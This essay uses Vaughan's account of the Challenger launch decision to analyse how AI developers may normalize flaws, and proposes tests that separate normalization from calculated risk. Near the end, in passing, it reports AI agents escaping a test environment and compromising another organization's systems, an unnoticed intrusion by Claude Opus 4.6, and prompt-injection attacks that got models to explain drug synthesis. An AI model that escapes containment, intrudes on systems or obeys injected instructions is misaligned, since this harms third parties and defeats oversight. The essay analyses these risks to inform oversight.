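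In her 1998 article, Vaughan states that no rules were violated in launch decisions about the boosters. That seems too strong, because the commission found that managers above Marshall had not been told of launch constraints, although NASA required it. Her narrower finding, that the acts which most shocked the commission were mostly routine, is better supported.

Before publication, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

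### Why nobody stopped

If people at NASA were following procedures, the question is why those procedures kept leading them to accept the damage. Vaughan gives three causes and argues that none would have been enough alone.

The first is what she calls the *production of culture*: the people who worked on the boosters came to share the belief that the joint was an acceptable risk. This *work group* included managers and engineers at both Marshall and Thiokol. They expected problems, because the shuttle was new and its boosters were meant to come back for repair and reuse. Each time they found damage, they identified a local cause and a remedy. NASA's procedures then required them to turn their remaining doubts into a yes-or-no decision. Once they had said yes, new damage looked alarming only if it was worse than the last.

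The pattern of the damage made it easier to accept. Vaughan describes some signals as mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones. After the erosion on STS-2, for instance, the field joints showed no damage until 41-B. Other signals were weak, because their cause, like the cold before 51-C, seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became routine. After eight of the nine flights in 1985, at least one O-ring showed signs of hot gas. Vaughan's remark that most launches had no booster anomalies is true only of the field joints, where seven of the 23 recovered pairs of boosters showed damage or heating. With the nozzle joints included, 14 pairs did.

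Engineers and managers came to accept the damage together. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared many of the charts used to recommend earlier flights. Even Boisjoly told the commission that his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions had been tests showing that the rings would seal in the first moments after ignition.

The second cause, the *culture of production*, came from outside the work group. Vaughan uses the term for shared beliefs about rigour, cost, schedule and rules that made continuing to launch seem proper. NASA had inherited a demand for numbers and rigorous method from the Apollo years. Its later dependence on launch fees made cost and schedule part of every engineer's job, and it added more procedures as it handed more work to contractors. Each of these pressures made it harder to stop launching. An engineer with a bad feeling but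 no figures had little to support an objection, and anyone who wanted to halt flights for months of tests needed a strong reason. Following every rule also made people more confident that their decisions were right.

One of Vaughan's interviews suggests how this affected what people noticed. A manager on the booster project told her in 1992 that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive hardware. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. He was speaking six years after the accident and may have misremembered what he thought before it, but the recollection does not flatter him. Cost seems to have influenced which problem he saw as serious, without his ever weighing money against lives.

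The third cause is *structural secrecy*, the way division of labour, hierarchy and specialization keep people from knowing what others know, without anyone hiding it. People higher up depended on the work group for their information, and each level of review received a shorter version. Thiokol's analysis after 51-C was 18 pages long and identified temperature as a concern when Mulloy took it to the reviewers at his own centre. The version that reached headquarters nine days later was one page long and did not mention temperature.

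Simple mistakes also hid the problem. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problem reports that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring reports, although it was still looking for a fix. Mulloy testified that he refused, but staff had already entered the reports as closed, so the launch constraint did not come up as an open item in the Challenger review.

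Still, on 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters officials on every known case of O-ring erosion. They recommended faster work on a solution and advised that it was "safe to continue flying" in the meantime. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to have required corrective action before the next flight. But the officials received the facts together with the work group's conclusion that flying was safe, and they had no independent analysis to check it against.

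### The evening of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the Challenger launch was far colder than anything the work group had accepted before. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. They asked for a meeting, and that evening 34 people joined a telephone conference without video, 14 at Thiokol's plant, 15 at Marshall and five at Kennedy. The following account draws on testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, except where Vaughan adds to it.

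The engineers argued that a cold rubber ring might seal the joint too slowly. As the pressure rose and the joint opened, the rubber had to spring outwards to stay in contact with the metal. Boisjoly compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a bench test the year before, a ring at 100°F had kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol expected the secondary ring to seal if it had to do so within 170 milliseconds of ignition, but its chances fell after that and were slight beyond 330 milliseconds. Boisjoly feared that a cold primary ring would seal so slowly that by the time it failed, it would be too late for the secondary ring to work.

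Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the ring temperature on flight 51-C. Vaughan writes that this was the first time Thiokol's engineers had recommended against a launch.

The engineers' charts made their case poorly. According to Vaughan, the engineers had set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They divided up the charts and faxed them without going over them together. Some of the material contradicted their conclusion. Flight 61-A had suffered blow-by at 75°F, and a ring had sealed at 30°F in two laboratory tests, though not in a real joint. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. The limit of 53°F was simply the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, and no test had shown that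 the rings became unsafe below it.

NASA's managers attacked the argument. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and at some point that night he complained that the rule might force NASA to wait until April to launch.

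Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but his colleagues muted the line for about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from 51-C. Both gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. The most senior manager, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then made the decision among themselves.

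Engineers reasoned that an O-ring that was slow to seal might let some gas through, but that a ring could lose 0.125 inches to erosion and still seal. That was more than twice the worst erosion found in any field joint. If the primary ring failed anyway, they expected the secondary ring to hold, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup three years earlier.

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. He realized only several days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

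When the line reopened at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. As Vaughan reconstructs it, the people at Marshall and Kennedy did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at Marshall and Kennedy had expected the launch to be called off. All but one of the engineers thought the cold would cause more damage but not a disaster. The one who feared a disaster had kept quiet during the conference because he did not think it was his place to speak.

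At Kennedy, Thiokol's representative, Allan McDonald, kept arguing. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to be the one explaining it to a board of inquiry. At about 11:30, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich to discuss rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-rings an issue for his own level of management, that his level had resolved it, and that it broke no launch rule.

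The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan thinks the three causes she found in the earlier decisions also shaped the decision that night: people judged the cold against a history of accepted damage, demanded numbers from engineers who had mostly observations, and followed their normal procedure in an unusual situation.

### The chart nobody drew

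The engineers had data that would have helped them, but when they discussed temperature that evening, they compared only the flights with ring damage. The temperatures for those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, and the blow-by on 61-A, one of the warmest, seemed to show that cold was not the cause.

They left out the undamaged flights, almost all of which had been warm. The commission later plotted every flight and found field-joint damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Those 20 include STS-4, whose boosters sank and could not be inspected, so the count should be three of 19.

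The relationship between cold and field-joint damage is strong for such a small number of flights. If the seven cases of damage had fallen at random among the 23 recovered pairs of boosters, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest flights would have been 35 in 8,855, or about one in 250. The leak test could have distorted the comparison, since all four cold flights came after engineers had raised its pressure, but the pattern persists among flights that had the higher-pressure test. The relationship is much weaker when the nozzle joints are included, which often suffered damage in warm weather too.

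| Damage counted | 63°F or below | 66°F or above | Chance that all the cold flights had damage if temperature made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field joints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | About 1 in 250 |
| Field joints, flights with the 200-pound leak test | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | About 1 in 90 |
| Field or nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | About 1 in 9 |

These odds slightly overstate the trend, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. No one could have learned from the chart how a ring would behave at 31°F, the commission's figure for Challenger's joints, which was 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. But the chart would have answered the objection about 61-A, and it was the kind of quantitative evidence NASA's managers were asking for. Vaughan believes it would have stopped the launch. She writes that the engineers already had the data, but that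 two of the commission's investigators, neither an engineer, analysed the trend after the accident.

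## Whether Challenger was a calculated risk, and tests for AI releases

The engineers had the decisive data but never plotted it, which looks like a mistake. Vaughan's critics have concentrated on other parts of the record that look more like choices. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of her case persuasive but thought she relied too heavily on NASA's compliance with its own procedures. He wrote that arguing from compliance to innocence "tends to assume what needs to be proven", since an official can also follow a rule to cover a decision he knows is reckless. He saw no clear evidence that anyone at NASA had done so.

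### The waived launch constraints

The dispute is sharpest over the launch constraint that Mulloy imposed after flight 51-B and then waived six times. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of safety. Mulloy's testimony, however, supports Vaughan's reading of a constraint as an extra review. He said that at each readiness review he had to present data on whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience.

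A 1980 letter from Marshall set a stricter standard. As the commission quotes it, a problem this serious remained a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight. Mulloy could say that the stronger leak test met this standard if the problem was a primary ring that never sealed, but the waivers did not meet it if the problem was erosion, because everyone expected more erosion.

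The written justification was also weak. The entry clearing 51-F, the first flight affected, in the problem report described at the commission's hearings cited a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch as confirmation that the secondary ring was seated. Engineers had just blamed a check at that pressure for missing the bad primary ring on 51-B. (The commission's report gives 200 pounds for 51-F, so the entry may have had the wrong figure.) Someone had also written by hand on the last page that the project manager could lift the constraint, so Mulloy, as project manager, could both impose a constraint and remove it.

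None of this shows that he expected to lose a shuttle. The clearest breach was Marshall's failure to report the constraint to Aldrich's level, but the commission's report is inconsistent even on that. The commission cites the reporting requirement in one chapter, but finds in another that no system made it imperative for all levels of management to consider constraints. That August, Marshall and Thiokol also briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion, which a manager trying to hide the problem would hardly have done. Aldrich complained that the briefing had bypassed his office, but it went to people above him.

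Sally Ride asked Mulloy why he had put no constraint on the field joint, the type of joint that later failed. He said he hadn't really thought about it, then suggested that erosion of primary rings was familiar by then, whereas damage to a secondary ring was new. His answer is close to what Vaughan's account predicts, because the familiar flaw no longer triggered the procedure.

### Pressure on the night before the launch

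Boisjoly told the commission he felt that management "was under a lot of pressure to launch". Asked where the pressure came from, he pointed to the comments by NASA's managers during the teleconference, but said he could not speak for his own managers. Mason, the most senior of them, told investigators that those comments hadn't made much difference to his thinking, though he had an obvious reason to say so.

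Thiokol had a commercial motive. Yet in a memo of 22 July 1985, Boisjoly had predicted that unless the company found a solution soon, it might lose the booster contract to a competitor or a flight might fail. Pleasing NASA would protect the contract only if the shuttle survived. Suppose losing a shuttle would cost Thiokol 1,000 times as much as annoying NASA with a delay. An amoral calculator would then approve the launch only if he thought the chance of disaster was below one in 1,000, which is close to believing that the launch is safe.

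Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, attacks Vaughan's book for calling the disaster a mistake, a word he thinks hides the choices behind it. He recounts that NASA's management officially put the chance of a crash at one in 100,000 per launch, which would mean one loss in nearly three centuries of daily flights. Feynman's estimate, based on past performance, was one in 100. NASA's assessors had judged a failure "remote" and then translated that word into one in 100,000. Allinson treats the figure as evidence of recklessness, but managers may have believed the risk was remote. The official figure doesn't show what they thought in private.

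McDonald's testimony is harder to reconcile with Vaughan's account. McDonald had argued at Kennedy that the booster was supposedly qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this "asinine", because such a large mass of insulating fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. The launch broke no rule on Mulloy's reading, but that reading would have allowed a launch at almost any air temperature.

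Individual decisions, as well as NASA's structure, kept information from moving up. That afternoon Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, had advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich to a possible delay. Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to. He said he had understood Thiokol's first call as raising questions, not as recommending a delay, and by the end of the evening Thiokol had recommended a launch in writing. His explanation is plausible, but deciding not to tell the programme manager, against a deputy's advice, is not what Vaughan means by structural secrecy. The commission saw a wider tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them up, and its case is stronger than Vaughan's on this point.

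However, a Marshall manager had started the discussion early that afternoon by asking whether the forecast cold worried anyone at Thiokol. People who had decided to run a known risk would have had little reason to ask. Meiksins instead takes the exchange as a sign that Thiokol's engineers may have been more worried beforehand than Vaughan's documents suggest. Once NASA raised the question, they made an extremely unusual recommendation against launching, even though they lacked hard numbers, and Vaughan seems to have had limited access to events inside the company.

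### Whether culture hides power

Charles Perrow, a sociologist of disasters, argued that explaining events by culture hides the use of power. He is best known for the theory of *normal accidents*, which holds that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually fail however carefully people run them. Vaughan's book classifies Challenger as a normal accident, but Allinson points out that Perrow did not.

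In *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, Dekker and Nyce (2013) make a similar complaint about safety research in general. They ask who gets to call something an error. In the inquiries into two crashes of the Boeing 737, for example, the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal. The fault was in the rudder's power-control units, and this kind of crash stopped after an expensive fix. AI developers, too, often write the main account of their own incidents.

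Dekker and Nyce also quote the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warns that using culture as both explanation and remedy obscures the different interests inside an organization and often leaves junior workers with the responsibility. Vaughan is an odd target for this warning, since Silbey (2009) counts her, along with Perrow, among the sociologists who are sceptical of "safety culture". But the warning does apply to a reading of Vaughan's book in which nobody in particular decided anything.

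Power clearly influenced the decision at Thiokol, where four managers made it without the engineers. Meiksins adds that NASA's position as the customer may have shaped what Thiokol was willing to say, that night and perhaps earlier. Allinson uses Vaughan's own findings about senior NASA officials against her. These officials cut safety staff and testing, and ignored a 1984 warning from the agency's safety panel that the shuttle was not yet an operational system. No one told the crews about the rings, and John Young, who headed the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal".

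Vaughan answers that she does hold the powerful responsible. In her account, officials in NASA, Congress and the administration made the political bargains that turned cheap, routine flights into a priority and put civilians on board. She says the outcry over mid-level managers drew attention away from these officials, but also that the officials did not intend harm. Her archive consists mostly of booster documents and interviews with people who worked on the shuttle, so it can't show much about what politicians knew.

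Perrow's charge therefore identifies a gap, but it doesn't show that managers at Marshall or Thiokol were amoral calculators, because a manager can have the power to impose a decision and also believe that it is safe. Some officials above them may still have knowingly traded safety for money, and people lower down may have come to treat the results as normal.

Allinson's deeper objection is that an urgent danger can oblige people to break rules, so following the reporting rules excuses nobody. Vaughan could agree, since she writes that people must answer for actions that cause social harm. Her claim is about what the managers believed, and people can be to blame for what they sincerely believe.

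### An explanation that could fit anything

Vaughan concedes that amoral calculation probably explains many other cases, but she also sees normalization in two of the best-known candidates for it, the electrical price-fixing and the Ford Pinto. She cites three books on atrocities, including Hannah Arendt's on Adolf Eichmann, as evidence that perpetrators saw their acts as conforming. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), an interview with Vaughan, quotes her as saying that the principle "applies across the board", from organizations the size of NASA down to the family. If the theory covers people who knew they were doing wrong as well as people who didn't, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

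Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether Challenger was a calculated risk. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same failure category as the boosters, and almost none of them ever destroyed anything. If the O-rings had held on the morning of 28 January, people might now read the booster documents as a record of sound engineering judgement.

Investigators applied the idea of normalization of deviance to Columbia's foam strikes only after the accident, so the loss of the shuttle wasn't a successful prediction, though it can seem like one. The case also differs from Challenger. As Vaughan describes it, foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had repeatedly defined this as an acceptable risk. But NASA did so without a proper hazard analysis, whereas the engineers' many analyses are central to her account of Challenger.

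Barkett and colleagues support the theory by citing a 2023 review of 33 studies by Nejc Sedlar and others. The review found signs of normalization in every high-risk industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. But because the signs appear in all these industries, finding them in one company is weak evidence that it is heading for a disaster.

The theory implies something about what people in an organization believe, what they compare a flaw with and what they write down, though it can't predict when a disaster will happen. It is easier to test on those beliefs, comparisons and records, which all exist before anything goes wrong.

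### Tests that do not need a disaster

Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of calculating management teams leave a message admitting the danger, but only 3% of sincere teams do. If the odds start even, finding such a message would raise the probability of calculation to about 91%. Finding none would lower it only to about 42%, because most calculating teams don't leave one. The lack of an incriminating memo in NASA's files is therefore weaker evidence against calculation than it seems. That evidence is stronger if the archive is very full, because a calculating team would then be more likely to have left some trace in it.

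The two accounts predict different things about a developer that releases a model with a known flaw:

| Evidence | If managers calculated | If the flaw had become normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private and public beliefs | In private they describe a danger that they deny or play down in public | They give the same reassurance in private as in public |
| Standard of comparison | They know the original standard and know that the model fails it | They compare the flaw with the last one they accepted, and may no longer mention the original standard |
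| Information that didn't arrive | Someone decided to withhold or disguise it | It dropped out through summaries, workload and division of labour |
| Rules | They break a rule they know applies, and conceal the breach | They follow the procedure and take that as a sign of safety |
| Gains and penalties | They weigh the gain against the likely penalty, and reconsider when the penalty rises | They discuss whether the flaw is within limits, and penalties hardly come up |

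Outsiders can most easily check what each model is compared against, because system cards are public and dated. Comparing a model with its predecessor proves little by itself, since that is a natural way to report progress. It is more worrying if the developer drops a fixed limit that appeared in earlier cards, or raises the limit after a model has exceeded it.

Private beliefs are harder to find out. Messages and drafts usually become public only through leaks, lawsuits or official inquiries, and people who expect an inquiry write with one in mind. Before a release, a developer could ask staff to record separately how likely they think a particular harm is. If their median answer were one in 50 and the company had publicly described the risk as negligible, the discrepancy would be worth knowing about before the harm occurred.

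The Challenger launch was a small natural test of how managers respond to penalties. McDonald reminded NASA's managers that a board of inquiry might one day ask who had approved the launch, and they still went ahead. Managers who foresaw no disaster would have done that, but so would managers who had calculated the risk and thought the chance of disaster was tiny.

A developer could match the right-hand column almost perfectly and still be right to release its model. If it has measured a flaw properly and the flaw is minor, its staff will also say the same thing in private as in public, follow their procedures and think little about penalties. The difference between good judgement and drift lies in why the limit moved. A careful developer can point to new evidence for each change, ideally evidence it had said in advance it would accept.

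### The conditions at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers show four of the conditions that produce normalization, including production pressure from competition among a handful of companies and rivalry between the United States and China. They believe this pressure has put the burden of proof on whoever argues for caution, as it did at Thiokol. Another condition is false assurance from prior success, when a company treats good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. They also find structural secrecy, because safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives, and a tester may document a flaw without having any say over the release.

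They consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. They draw a comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and the regulator's managers had overruled their own engineers. AI developers write their safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has passed. Much of the expertise needed to check this work is also inside the companies, because people acquire it by building the models.

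The parallel is reasonable, but most of these conditions would also encourage an amoral calculator. Production pressure raises the gain from an early release, weak oversight lowers the chance of a penalty, and structural secrecy lets an executive avoid learning something awkward. Only false assurance is specific to normalization, since a calculator doesn't need to believe that the model is safe.

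Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", since companies that are learning could also change their policies and lose safety researchers. They also point out that AI researchers have thought and published far more about such dangers than people at NASA or Boeing had at a comparable stage. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but the line between a worrying anomaly and a model's ordinary behaviour is often unclear. Without a clear original standard, it is hard to show that anyone has departed from it.

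One proposed test is to collect the successive versions of each developer's safety framework and system cards, code every change as stricter or looser, and compare the dates of the changes with those of safety incidents and competitors' moves. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become more precise or more demanding. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, and the wording should become more permissive.

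This can be done with public documents, but dates alone could mislead. If rivals released 24 major models a year at random times, about 60% of all dates would fall within two weeks after a release, so most revisions would closely follow one by chance. Researchers would have to compare the real pattern with that baseline, and the people coding the changes should not know the dates. A rival's release can also provide safety information, because a developer learns something about the danger of releasing its own model when a competitor's similar one has been in public use for months.

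OpenAI's overhaul of its safety controls in August 2026 shows how the test would work. A month earlier, agents that the company was evaluating had escaped their test environment and compromised another organization's systems. Judging only by the timing, OpenAI seems to have learned from the incident, but one revision can't establish a pattern.

The test separates normalization from learning but not from amoral calculation, because an amoral calculator would also loosen a policy after a competitor's launch. Choosing between Vaughan's account and its rival would still require evidence of what people inside the company believed when they made the change.

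### Rules that a developer can rewrite

A broken rule at NASA was informative because managers couldn't repeal some of the rules they worked under. Mulloy could interpret a launch constraint generously, but he could not abolish the requirement to report it to the level above, so the commission was able to find Marshall in breach. An AI developer that wants to release a model can amend its framework first. Amoral calculators would then comply because they no longer need to break the rule, and so would people who have come to see the flaw as normal and don't want to break it. Compliance is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of company it is.

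A framework may even include what Barkett and colleagues call competitive-adjustment provisions, clauses that let a developer change its requirements in response to what rivals do. A company that relaxes its safeguards under such a clause is following its own rules. Loose wording can allow the same thing without any amendment, much as it did when Mulloy interpreted the 40°F limit. Laws that rely on companies' own frameworks have the same weakness.

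An investigator learns more by comparing a release with the version of the framework that was in force when the developer first recorded the flaw. If the release would have violated that version, the investigator can ask who proposed changing the framework, whether they had already seen the test results, and what reason they gave at the time. If an executive asked for the change after the model failed testing, and mentioned the launch date in private but not in the published explanation, that would point to calculation. A series of small amendments that nobody remembers as loosening the framework would point to normalization.

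### Motivated reasoning and wilful blindness

All of these tests assume that people either believed in the danger or did not, but often they are somewhere in between. In *motivated reasoning*, someone who wants a particular conclusion judges the evidence for it more leniently than the evidence against it, and ends up sincerely believing it. In *wilful blindness*, someone suspects an unwelcome fact and avoids confirming it, usually so they can later deny having known.

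Part of the Challenger teleconference looks like motivated reasoning. NASA officials did not accept Boisjoly's bench tests and observations as proof that cold was dangerous, yet Mulloy relied partly on the two laboratory tests at 30°F, which had not used a real joint. According to Boisjoly, Thiokol's managers drew up points to support their decision after Mason's remark about the management hat, and no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching.

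Vaughan's idea that pressure shapes what people notice resembles motivated reasoning, but the two should differ in who believes the flaw is acceptable. Normalization spreads through a group, so it should also convince people with nothing to gain from a release. Motivated reasoning should be weaker among people whose pay or standing doesn't depend on the answer. Before the earlier flights, engineers and managers agreed that the damage was acceptable, which supports Vaughan. The night before the Challenger launch, they divided largely by rank at Thiokol. Self-interest could explain that split, but so could the managers' distance from the hardware.

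At an AI developer, motivated reasoning might show up as treating passes and failures differently. Suppose a flawed model has a one-in-five chance of passing a safety evaluation by luck. If the team accepts any pass at once but reruns a failure up to three times, the model will pass 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Everyone involved may believe the final result, and each rerun may have had a defensible technical reason. An investigator would want to know whether the team had ever rerun a test that the model had passed.

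Wilful blindness leaves a gap in the record rather than a bad argument. A developer might cancel an evaluation after a worrying trial run, or tell staff to stop collecting a certain kind of user report. There is then no result to hide, and private messages may contain a suspicion but no clear statement of danger. Criminal courts in the United States and England often treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. It is closer to calculation than to normalization, because the person is usually protecting themselves against a penalty they can imagine.

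But failing to ask a question is not enough to show wilful blindness. At about five on the morning of the launch, William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53°F. He also saw Kilminster's signed recommendation to go ahead, and he did not raise the matter with Aldrich. He told the commission that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. He was wilfully blind only if he suspected this and chose not to find out. His testimony doesn't show that, and a signed recommendation from the contractor is an ordinary reason to stop asking.

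## How releases without disaster lower the perceived risk

By the morning Lucas saw the signed recommendation, NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times and brought every crew home. A record like that is evidence of safety, but much weaker than it seems.

If the chance of losing the shuttle is q on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − q)²⁴. Statisticians often turn such a run into an upper limit by finding the value of q that would produce it only 5% of the time:

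q = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the record made a loss rate above about 11.7% per flight implausible, but did little to rule out lower rates. At Feynman's estimate of one loss in 100, NASA would have had a 79% chance of 24 safe flights. At the official figure of one in 100,000, the chance would have been almost 100%. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the official figure as under Feynman's, although the two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to lower the upper limit from 11.7% to 1%, which would have taken about 33 years at the 1985 rate of nine flights a year.

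The formula also assumes that every flight carries the same risk, but the Challenger launch was far colder than the others. In 1989, statisticians used the damage on 23 earlier flights to estimate how the danger changed with temperature. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been at least 2% if NASA had waited for a 60°F day. The 13% is above the 11.7% limit, even though it covers only one way of losing a shuttle and the limit covers them all. No earlier flight had been nearly that cold, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve the statisticians fitted. But they could estimate the risk of a cold launch because they used the damage, which a count of safe flights leaves out.

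An AI developer usually has a shorter run without a disaster than NASA had. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 26% per release. Counting uses instead of releases gives a much lower limit. Suppose people had run 10 million sessions with an AI agent, a model that takes actions such as browsing or sending email, and none had led to a serious theft. The limit would be about three thefts per 10 million sessions, so a billion more sessions could still lead to about 300.

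Neither count is strong evidence of how a new model will behave, because training can give it behaviour that no earlier version showed. New uses also bring new risks. A model that only answers questions can give bad advice, but one that reads a user's email and makes payments can lose the user's money, and years of safe conversation are little evidence about that risk. Attackers also adapt, and once somebody finds an attack that works, others can copy it, so failures may come close together after a long quiet period. A developer will also count an unnoticed failure as a success, as happened for months with the intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past releases as precedent rather than proof, and asking for fresh evidence of safety with each generation of models.

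### Lucky escapes

Many of the shuttle's safe flights were *near misses*, events that avoided disaster partly by luck. Whether a near miss should reassure people depends on what they record about it.

In a hypothetical example, a shuttle joint is equally likely to be sound or fragile. If it is sound, it suffers damage on 10% of flights, and the damage destroys the shuttle one time in 1,000. If it is fragile, it suffers damage on half of all flights, and the damage destroys the shuttle one time in five. The shuttle comes back with a damaged joint. If they both reason correctly, an engineer who takes the damage into account will raise the probability that the joint is fragile from 50% to 80%, because fragile joints suffer damage much more often, while a manager who knows only that the shuttle came back will lower it to 47%.

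Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to react like the manager even when they know that disaster was narrowly avoided. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The ratings were similar for success and a near miss, and significantly different only for failure.

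In a second set of experiments, participants chose how much risk to take. Screenshots published by Dillon and Tinsley show that students planned daily operations, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and earned money according to the results. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Participants with the near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

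Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. They conclude that near misses lowered the felt risk without necessarily making people think failure was less likely. They suspect that people calculate risk by following rules, while the feeling comes from associations with past outcomes.

If the same thing happens at AI developers, it is harder to find out what staff privately believe. They might give an investigator the same probability of harm that they gave two years earlier, and the company might print it in a system card, even though none of them worried about it anymore. An investigator might detect this change by asking staff before a release what precautions they would insist on, but would miss it by asking only for estimates.

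Dillon and Tinsley's experiments were short exercises for individuals, whereas NASA's engineers analysed most of their near misses at length. The results apply more naturally to senior officials, who saw only summaries.

Near misses can also frighten people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) report in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people take more risks when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and become more careful when they interpret it as a disaster that almost happened. People could remember the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 either way.

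People seem much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and an article from AIHA, the American Industrial Hygiene Association, calls the research on this "unequivocal." Expertise does not reliably prevent this reaction. In studies of flooding and hurricanes summarized by Newswise, professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after a near miss. But in three later experiments, messages that stressed accountability or the importance of a project led MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically.

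### The same pattern in other industries

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), which Barkett and colleagues cite, looks for the pattern in working organizations. It covers 33 of the 147 papers found in a search of four databases in February 2021. One of its seven themes is a lack of negative consequences. People take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the way they do the job.

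Experienced pilots told interviewers that they had grown used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots. Train drivers had changed how they interpreted signals so they could run faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. According to another paper, departures from procedure tended to vary with the time since the last accident.

The review also cites a count showing that anomaly reports at NASA fell over time before both the Challenger and the Columbia disasters. The researchers who made the count thought the reports fell because NASA had become used to the anomalies, not because it had fixed them. In the clearest case, NASA downgraded foam loss from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item" only months before foam destroyed Columbia. After Challenger, one of the managers responsible for the boosters said they had thought they were taking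 "essentially the same risk" as on every launch since they first saw erosion.

The review is weaker evidence that success breeds complacency than its length suggests. Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the terms "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization" and dropped those that did not discuss the idea, so they were bound to find it in every industry. They classified 13 of the 33 papers as conceptual articles and did not score the papers for quality. A collection like this also provides no information about companies that were right to relax a standard after a long safe period.

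Several papers describe a pattern directly relevant to AI, in which a new protective measure makes people feel safer, so they treat it as a solution to the problem and drop older precautions. The measure may work as intended and still leave the whole system no safer.

### Prompt injection

A language model takes in its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. Attackers exploit this in prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) compares the model with a worker at a drive-through window. The worker will rarely hand over the cash to someone pretending to be the head of security, because people are much better than models at sensing that something is off and stopping to think.

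Language models may always be vulnerable to attack. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, researchers argued that no one can make them fully secure, because of how the models identify who is giving them instructions. According to Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, the researchers used this weakness to get popular models to explain how to synthesize cocaine.

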